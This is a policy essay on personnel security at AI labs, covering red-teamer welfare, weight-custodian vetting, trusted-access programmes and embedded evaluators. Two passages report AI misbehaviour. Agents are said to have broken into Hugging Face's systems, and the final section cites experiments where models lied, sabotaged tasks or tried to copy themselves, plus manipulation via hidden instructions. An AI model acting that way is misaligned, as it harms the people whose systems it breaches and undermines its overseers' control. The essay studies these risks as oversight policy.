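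To help red-teamers with role-play, Pendse and colleagues borrow methods that actors use to separate themselves from a character. A red-teamer could use a different account and chat application when posing as an abuser, then discuss with colleagues how it felt. Team leaders could vary the subjects so nobody spends months on the same kind of cruelty. These methods are easy to try, though Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

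Companies may find secrecy easier to relax than they expect. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had talked about their job with more people had less severe symptoms of depression. Talking may have helped, or people who felt worse may have withdrawn from others. Either way, a company can state in its confidentiality agreements that staff may discuss how the work affects them, and may tell a therapist what kind of material they see without revealing the prompts that defeated the safeguards, which a therapist does not need.

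Some protections for moderators do not carry over to red-teamers. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a system that modifies hate speech before moderators read it, but a red-teamer often has to see the exact words to judge what the model did. Software could still sort the model's answers first, so that a person reads only the doubtful ones.

Opt-outs let people decide for themselves, provided they know what the material contains and lose nothing by refusing it. Crowdworkers, whom companies hire online for individual tasks, have less access to support than employees and little recourse if the work harms them, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025). If they are paid only for completed tasks, refusing one costs them money. A company that wants crowdworkers to be able to refuse freely should offer them other work at the same pay.

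When some testers refuse work, others have to do it. If six red-teamers share 60 hours of disturbing material a week, each has ten hours. If two opt out and the total stays the same, the other four have 15 hours each, and the next person to find it too much may feel unable to say so. The company then has to hire more testers, test less, or leave more testing to software, which may miss failures that a person would think to look for.

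## Monitoring, withdrawing and contesting access

Suppose the imagined company vets Inês and appoints her weight custodian, a post she may hold for ten years. In that time she could fall into debt, gain access that nobody meant her to keep, or hear from someone threatening her brother. The company has to notice such changes and be able to cut off her access within hours. It also needs a way to correct the mistake if it cuts off the wrong person.

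### Why a hiring decision goes out of date

Most known insiders became threats after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and deliberate infiltration is less common. Hiring checks are better at catching infiltrators, so they do little about the more common problem. But the known cases include only insiders who were caught. Trained infiltrators may hide better than employees who become threats later, so the true share of infiltrators could be higher.

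Access also tends to grow because nobody cancels old permissions, employees remember what they have learned, and some insiders deliberately seek more access. Martin and Mercer give the example of Edward Snowden, who exploited and then expanded his access to US government systems to take huge quantities of classified information.

The US government used to reassess people with security clearances every five or ten years. Under a reform launched in 2018, it is replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*.

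### Inês's first year as custodian

The company wants Inês to start before the courts in Lisbon have answered its questions. US officials face the same delay, and RAND's list of government vetting steps includes an interim clearance before the full background investigation. The company could meet the SL5 draft's demand for compensating controls in this period by having Inês escorted at work and withholding her part of the key that releases the weights. Her access should expire after, say, 60 days unless the investigators have finished. Otherwise nobody has much reason to hurry, and provisional access can become permanent.

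Once she has full access, she receives the closest monitoring in the company. Software records what she does on the weight storage and compares it with her usual work. The office coordinator is checked only occasionally. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of this monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

Inês also has to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept limits on second jobs. A spy could ignore all these duties, but they make the company's records easier to interpret, because an undeclared trip then needs explaining. Custodians also accept restrictions that apply after they leave. These address another danger that Martin and Mercer describe, which is that former employees may still use their knowledge or access to do harm. In California, where agreements not to work for a competitor are generally void, the company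 would have to rely mostly on confidentiality terms, cancelling credentials and changing keys.

Under the draft, the company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose monitoring raises concerns.

The scheduled screenings offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose someone becomes untrustworthy at a random moment, and each screening has a 60% chance of detecting it. The next screening is on average half an interval away, and each missed detection adds a full interval. If *T* is the interval and *s* the chance of detection, the average delay is *T*(1/*s* − ½), or about 1.17*T* in this example.

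| Time between screenings | Average delay if every screening succeeds | Average delay if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 6.5 months | 15 months |
| 18 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |

The real delay is probably longer, because whatever fooled the investigators once may fool them again. The draft's intervals are much better than five years, but a custodian who became disloyal would still have over a year to act. Two-person approval and limits on copying therefore have to protect the weights in the meantime.

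Eight months after Inês starts, the software flags her for opening the release procedure for a model she does not look after, two days after an undeclared trip to Macau. The company suspends her access that afternoon, including her part of the key and the permissions of any AI agent that acts for her. She stays on full pay, and her colleagues hear only that she is away from the role.

The company then opens an inquiry. The SL5 draft has security, legal and human resources staff work together on such cases, which helps because each may know something the others do not. Inês explains that her brother had a heart attack and she flew out the same night. Her manager confirms that he had asked her to cover for a sick colleague who looks after the other model. The company restores her access, records in writing that it has cleared her, and reminds her to report urgent trips as soon as she can.

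If her explanation had failed, the company could have moved her to a SenL-3 job without dismissing her. It can reasonably remove a custodian's access to the weights on weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss her.

### Whether monitoring catches insiders early

Nobody seems to have good figures on how well monitoring detects insiders who misuse their access. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, reviewed AI tools that nuclear sites could use to detect insiders. They found that known incidents are so rare that developers have to test these tools on substitute measures, which may not predict how well the tools work in practice. For example, a tool that catches actors pretending to steal may miss a real thief who knows how the tool works.

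NIST is more optimistic, citing "compelling evidence" that visible trouble at work, such as disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues, often precedes some types of insider crime. That evidence comes from studying crimes after they happened, so it does not show how many disgruntled employees never commit one. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs of emerging insider risk.

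Monitoring is probably better at catching acts than at predicting who will commit them. A log of a custodian trying to copy the weights at night is direct evidence, unlike a log of her arguing with her manager. But an alarm that sounds only when the copying starts leaves very little time to stop it.

False alarms also accumulate, because monitoring never stops. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each month at random, about 11% will have been flagged at least once after a year and 45% after five years. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a parent who works at night or an engineer whose job takes her into unfamiliar systems.

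Baweja and colleagues warn that false alarms can damage people's reputations and employment, and they want humans to be able to explain any decision that affects someone's livelihood. The number of good employees who resign because of such alarms is unknown, but in a team of four custodians, a single resignation would remove a quarter of the people who can release the weights. Colleagues who saw an innocent person treated badly might also not report their own worries about a workmate, and the company would lose a source of warnings that software cannot replace.

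British guidance for defence suppliers treats continuing checks partly as a matter of welfare. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* calls this work "aftercare" and expects a supplier's security staff to collaborate with its human resources and welfare staff. It also expects the board to oversee this work and recommends a full review of personnel risks at least twice a year. It covers subcontractors' staff too if the supplier sponsors their clearances. An AI company could apply this idea by offering a custodian in debt a loan before anyone else does. But staff may stop confiding in welfare officers who pass information to security.

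### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Whoever controls access can use that control to punish dissent. An employee who tells the directors that security is poor may well be unhappy with management and in conflict with colleagues, and NIST treats both as possible warning signs. The manager who reports her may sincerely believe she is a risk. Monitoring makes control over access easier to abuse, because a company that has kept years of an employee's messages can usually find a rule she has broken.

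In spring 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo of The Information. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel his account of being fired by OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft of its model weights and key algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient". After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning for it. The following year a company lawyer asked him about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI searched his digital records and found that he had shared a document on safety planning with three outside researchers. He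 says that he had removed a sensitive detail, that colleagues often shared ideas this way, and that the confidential material OpenAI identified was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. By his account, the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because he had already been warned over the memo.

OpenAI denies the connection. A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. She added that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

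The two sides agree that he wrote the memo and shared a document outside the company, but disagree about whether the memo turned a minor breach into a dismissal. His account is much more detailed, but he had an obvious interest in telling it that way, and employers rarely discuss personnel cases in public. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar documents. If it had let them off, his explanation would look much stronger. The second dismissal might support OpenAI's account, but it is hard to tell without knowing what that researcher had shared.

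The company also offered Aschenbrenner equity worth nearly $1 million, which he says he turned down because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it. Patel suggested that someone who had signed it could not have given the interview, and Aschenbrenner replied, "Quite possibly not." An employer can therefore discourage criticism even after taking away someone's access.

### What SB 53 would have changed

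The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has since given some AI employees specific protection. The governor approved it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That was too late for Aschenbrenner, but his case is a useful test of the law.

SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably have covered him, but it would not cover an office coordinator or an outside red-teamer on contract. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. Sending the memo to board members would probably be protected, but sharing a planning document with outside researchers would not.

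Whether the memo's contents would be protected is a harder question. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other provisions. In 2024 many specialists would have disputed that a stolen model was so dangerous. Anthropic's president told The New York Times that year that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful. An employee who sees a danger before others do may therefore have the weakest protection. The second ground is easier to meet because large developers must now publish how they secure unreleased model weights and follow what they publish. A memo showing a breach of either duty could qualify even if no catastrophe was near.

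SB 53 also covers dismissals with mixed motives. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. If a court believed Aschenbrenner's account of what he was told, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed him for sharing the document alone. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.

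Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who makes a report receives monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors receive quarterly summaries (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). This channel would have let Aschenbrenner reach the board without signing his name, but he had already shown the memo to colleagues, so its author would have been easy to guess. Close monitoring could also identify custodians who use the channel, for example through a log of who opened the reporting page. The company could avoid this by having an outside firm run the channel on a system that the company's security staff cannot see.

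### Reasons, a reply and an independent review

A company should be able to suspend a custodian before hearing her side, because a theft could happen before a hearing is over. The company should then tell her the reasons, let her respond, and have someone independent review the decision. The personnel controls in the SL5 draft don't include an appeal, though a company could add one.

The US government offers people more protection. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) directs agencies to ensure that their vetting staff treat people with "fairness, dignity, and respect", which is hard to enforce by itself. Under a more specific presidential order from 1995, someone who loses a clearance receives a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and may see the documents behind it, reply in writing and appear in person. They can then appeal to a panel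 of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold parts of this procedure to protect national security.

The company's reasons have to be specific enough for Inês to answer. If it tells her only that it has "concerns about her conduct", she cannot know that her brother's illness is relevant. The company can tell her which files and which trip led to its concerns without revealing how the software works. This would give a real spy some information, but the spy would already know what she opened and where she went.

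The reviewer should not report to anyone the suspended person has criticised. At the imagined company, an outside arbitrator could automatically review every suspension of someone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. A spy might raise a concern to qualify for this review, but she would gain nothing more and would stay suspended during it. The company should also set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that it cannot remove someone by leaving a suspension in place without ever making a decision.

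### Why courts seldom review clearances

People who lose a government clearance can seldom get a court to decide whether they deserved to lose it, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal workers' cases.

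The justices ruled by five to three that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the president's constitutional powers include control over national security information. They also described the decision as a prediction about what someone might do, and said outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it. The dissenters argued that Congress had given employees like Egan a hearing on the substance of their cases.

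The argument about prediction has some force, because no evidence can prove that a person will never betray a secret. But accepting it makes retaliation easy to hide, since an official can describe a dislike of someone's opinions as a doubt about their future conduct. The ruling allowed Congress to provide otherwise, and Congress has since forbidden agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for protected whistleblowing. Appeals under that ban stay mostly within the executive branch. In another 1988 case, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims in court.

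*Egan* does not protect an AI company that withdraws access under its own rules. If Inês sued for discrimination or for retaliation under SB 53, a court could examine the company's reasons. But American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so she has no general right to the explanation and appeal that a federal clearance holder receives.

If the company moved her post into the government's clearance system, an option Thiergart and colleagues raise for improving vetting, she would gain a formal appeal. But if officials revoked her clearance and the company dismissed her for lacking one, a court would probably refuse to review whether the revocation was justified. Government clearances might therefore help keep spies away from the weights but make it harder for a critic to prove retaliation.

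## Giving outsiders less-restricted models

An AI company can suspend its own weight custodian within hours and hear her side the next day. It has much less control over a hospital's security team, or over a freelance researcher who uses its model from another country. Some of these outsiders need a model that refuses less than the public version, so developers have set up trusted-access programmes that provide one to verified users.

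### Why developers verify users

A security engineer who finds a flaw in her hospital's patient-records software might ask a model to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, so that she can prove the flaw is serious and check that the repair works. An extortionist who wants to lock up the same records could send an identical request. Refusing both requests leaves the hospital worse defended, but answering both helps the extortionist. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

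OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) relies on this argument. It holds that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as the model. Approved users work through the developer's service and never receive the weights, so their access is closer to a capability tester's than to a custodian's, and the developer can cut it off at any time.

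A developer can avoid part of the problem by giving customers the results of a model's work instead of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can steer the model directly, and the risk is much lower if they receive only a patch or a security alert. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws but can't ask it for anything else. This arrangement doesn't suit penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, because they often need the exploit itself.

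### Five tiers at two companies

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals. In April it added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. (Red teams here are people who attack computer networks with the owner's permission, not people who test AI models.)

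According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, protect the account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. The key keeps thieves out of honest users' accounts but does not screen out dishonest applicants. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations fill in a form and go through business verification, and OpenAI then checks their suitability. Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches on access for particular people or projects.

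Anthropic's programme used to have one level of access but has had three since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes these levels in more detail than OpenAI describes its tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What they must show | What it unlocks | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; a defensive purpose | Fewer refusals on several general models | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on the flagship, Astra |
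| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Stronger verification; tighter access controls | Specialised cyber models; exploit development; fewer refusals on Astra | GPT-6 Cyber, unless OpenAI approves it separately |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; a description of their security work; basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing and developing exploits |
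| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing; background checks; controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 users | High-risk tests of critical systems |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems; work that Red Team Access blocks | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users | Everything Anthropic bans in all tiers |

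Some bans apply at every level. OpenAI's users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme for clients needs a separate approval for each service it offers.

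These tiers use much of the SL5 draft's method for staff. More dangerous access requires more proof, and Red Team Access also tests competence. An in-house team can qualify with certified testers, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test, along with evidence of the organisation's security programme. Such documents are harder to fake than a description of one's work.

Outsiders are vetted much less thoroughly than custodians. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to check anyone's background. For Red Team Access, it asks the organisation to attest that it runs background checks, so Anthropic relies on the organisation's vetting and may never learn how thorough it was. Monitoring has to make up for some of the lighter vetting. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse,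 and OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used the model.

### Biology

Neither company offers individuals an open route to its less-restricted biology models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to represent an organisation and have a research purpose that fits its mission. The form also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person in charge of them. The organisation must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

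OpenAI has a separate family of biology models, GPT-Rosalind, with a Discovery tier for everyday science and a Research tier for frontier work. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research, which needs a further review.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the public model passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it announced an access programme, developed with the US government, for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. It expected to open enrolment soon, but at that point scientists could join only by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

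The stricter treatment seems reasonable because nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, while a company can often repair software after an attack. An institution can also supervise the laboratory work, which a developer cannot do if it sees only questions and answers.

### Project Glasswing and selection by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. It gave the model to a chosen group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40 and contrasted this approach with OpenAI's plan to let any defender apply. Anthropic later said there were roughly 50.

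In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, choosing them mainly for what they protect. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Developers who invite organisations in this way first consider how much good the access would do, whereas those who take applications usually start with whether the applicant is safe.

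Access by invitation suits the first weeks of a dangerous model's release, because the developer can start with organisations it already knows, watch a small number of users closely, and give them time to repair their software before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the partners used the model, but it does not show that they found more flaws than a group chosen through applications would have.

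The weakness of selecting organisations one at a time is that an organisation nobody thought of has no way to show that it qualifies. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, far more than it could select this way. OpenAI objected in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers at first, so the two companies differed less than its objection suggests.

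By October Anthropic had largely switched to taking applications. A freelance researcher can now apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model that only a few dozen organisations could use in April. Defense Access has more safeguards than the higher tiers. Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, while every other applicant for that tier faces a review with the US government.

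### Individuals, small firms and foreign organisations

Both programmes again exclude people by class, because individuals may apply only for the lowest tier. For example, a freelance researcher who has spent ten years finding flaws in banking software and reporting them to the banks cannot apply for Red Team Access in her own name, however good her record. A new recruit at a testing firm can use it if the firm has named the recruit's team in its application and the recruit meets the security requirements.

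There are good reasons to prefer organisations to individuals. A firm can check its staff, control their devices and notice when someone works on a target that no client has mentioned. It also has assets and a reputation to lose. But these are reasons to require supervision and secure equipment, which some individuals could also arrange, for instance by working under a firm that reviews their logs.

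The exclusion also depends partly on whether the applicant is a company. Under Anthropic's rules, a testing firm can use as evidence a recent credit in its own name for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Amara might qualify by registering a company and reporting her next discovery through it, though she would still need to meet the security controls, and Anthropic does not guarantee approval. If she reports no new flaw, her company would need to be at least a year old and have two certified testers, so she could not qualify while working alone.

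Location can also affect access. The earlier October version of Anthropic's rules listed the legal environment an organisation operates in as a factor, including the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. In that version, Anthropic also promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current version omits this list. Because a company cannot change the laws it operates under, Anthropic would in effect exclude companies by country if it gave the legal environment enough weight, even though considering a country's laws is not the same as barring everyone in it.

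In biology, OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities, so a laboratory in Lisbon, for example, would have to apply through a business agreement.

### Access through a contractor

In April 2026, the month Project Glasswing began, unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Vetting organisations does little to prevent this, because a developer may vet a bank thoroughly and still know nothing about the staff of an outside firm who can log in to the same system.

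Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations with 75 users each, and one user in 1,000 would misuse the model or lend someone a login. The chance that a given organisation has at least one such user is about 7%, so most organisations would have none. But the developer should expect about 15 such users among the 15,000 people with access. With 25 users per organisation, it should expect five.

Anthropic's current rules would make access through a contractor harder, whether or not they were a response to the April incident. An organisation that relies on outside testers cannot share its access with them, because the testing firm must submit its own application. In the two higher tiers, administrators can add only members of the team named in the application, who must use company accounts and devices. OpenAI requires a single company login for Daybreak Red and, by default, accepts API requests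 to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These controls do not prevent an approved user from misusing a model on an approved device.

### Identity without intent

Identity checks do not show what someone plans to do with a model. In 2026, Anthropic blocked several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The users had hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their work, and Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon. An identity check might have revealed that their location was false, but a scientist with a real job and a plausible project would have passed it.

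OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says they work together with other safeguards. That is a fair reply for casual crime, since someone who has handed over a passport is easier to trace and probably harder to tempt. But a criminal group can respond by stealing a verified account or recruiting a certified tester.

How people use the model is better evidence of intent than anything they write on a form, but it can still mislead, because an exploit against a client's server looks much like one against a stranger's in the developer's records. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It could also ask to see the written permission for a random sample of tests. This would add little work for honest firms, since they need that permission anyway.

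### Refusals that nobody explains

OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" to decide who gets the more advanced capabilities. The factors it now lists include risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, but it does not say how much each one counts. A rejected applicant cannot tell from these factors what would have changed the decision.

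Some users on OpenAI's forum report losing access they had been granted. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one writes that he had Blue for over a month, lost it through a fault that OpenAI confirmed, and then failed the repeat check. He says support staff told him they could not change the result. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, lost access after a single day without explanation. These complaints are unverified and don't show how often this happens. If they are accurate, though, OpenAI has automated the decision without giving anyone in support the power to correct it.

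Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and suggests that they submit stronger evidence. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Outsiders therefore have less protection than the suspended custodian in the previous section, who could expect reasons and an independent review. Most outsiders also have less at stake, because they can still use the public model. However, a testing firm that loses access could also lose clients who expect it to use the less-restricted model.

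Developers have reason to keep some criteria secret, because an attacker who knows them can tailor an application to match. This argument is strong for the signals that software uses to detect false identities, but weak for evidence that is slow or expensive to produce, such as a bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for a year. A developer loses very little by publishing that kind of requirement in full.

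### An advantage for large firms

OpenAI first named participants in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), which lists 17 organisations. Eight were banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and most of the rest were technology and security companies. An attack on a large bank would harm many people, so the list doesn't prove favouritism. But such firms already have the certificates, legal staff and security teams that an application requires, which a small water company usually lacks.

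Early access is also worth money. A security company that had Mythos Preview in April could improve its products for six months before a smaller competitor could apply for a comparable model.

Both companies have responded with subsidies. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to security groups, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for cheaper access. OpenAI is also training state and local defenders in a pilot described in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. Credits lower the price but don't make it easier for an organisation to prove it qualifies, so the training may do more for a water company with one overworked technician. Anthropic's route for small testing firms, which requires two certified testers and a year-old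 registration, addresses the problem of proof more directly.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some outsiders need to see far more than a less-restricted model. Embedded evaluators, for example, are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

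Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedded evaluators. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have used it internally for months, and the testers cannot see how the company monitors it or responds to warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

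So far, the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first was the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

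On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and sets a condition for independence: evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet this condition because it is so large that its future is unlikely to depend on any single client, but it does not meet the stricter condition in the open letter.

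One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that METR's team of six cannot audit such a company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Another calls the access the best news of his week. Both may be right. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but their silence on everything else would not mean approval.

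### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run but cannot switch to another run that concerns it more.

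OpenAI's approach follows the usual rule of giving people only the access their work requires. This is a sound way to protect secrets, but it suits evaluators badly because the most important problem may be somewhere nobody thought to give them access to. A better compromise would be to let evaluators read widely on the company's own machines while preventing them from copying weights or code. Their posts would then have high access exposure, so the company would have to vet them like senior staff.

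Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it may tell the public. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but they might not know whether it matters.

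Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. As with Aschenbrenner's dismissal, outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the employees shared. SB 53 would probably not protect them for talking to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the fear by giving staff written permission to answer evaluators' questions.

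A company has good reason to vet anyone who will read its code and training records, but it could also use vetting to keep out a researcher who has criticised it. To prevent this, the evaluators' organisation could choose its own team and have it vetted by a security firm that both sides accept. The firm would tell the company only whether each person had passed, and the organisation could publish how many people the company still refused to admit.

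## AI systems as candidates

A company can ask a security firm to vet outside evaluators before admitting them, but it has no comparable service for the AI agents that now write code, test it and check each other's changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes teams of agents that look for bugs in nearly every code change at the company. In August, GitHub extended its AI reviewer to changes from bots, including its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

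Suppose the imagined company wants to make its new model, Heron, the AI monitor that watches its agents and stops harmful steps. A product manager also wants Heron to approve code and eventually to decide when a new model is ready for release. The company could bar AI systems from any of these roles, or judge Heron on evidence, as it judged Marek.

### Models as insiders

In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) divide security measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. For a model, the first group would be tests of its abilities and conduct, and the second would include software that detects unusual behaviour and a channel for staff to report concerns. They also recommend having models from different vendors check each other's work and using "extreme caution" before deploying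 a fully autonomous system.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research memorandum addressed to the US government, argues that a model on a classified network could misuse its access or make a harmful mistake, as an employee could. Most official rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. The memorandum recommends that officials test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. It also recommends that they define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and how they will then contain it, revoke its authority and review the case.

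Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That describes the damage reasonably well, since a deleted database is equally lost whoever deleted it, but it is less convincing as a guide to prevention. A foreign government might pressure an employee by threatening their parents, whereas it could try to manipulate Heron by hiding instructions in a document that Heron reads. Prosecution deters some employees, but Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether a model can be accountable in any meaningful sense, or who should answer for it instead.

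The evidence about motives is also weaker for models. Pistillo and colleagues list laboratory experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves, but accept that this does not show they would do so in ordinary use. Martin and Mercer add that apparent deceit may come from ambiguous instructions or patterns in the training data. Because withdrawing Heron's access is not a punishment, the company can respond to Heron's actions without first proving intent.

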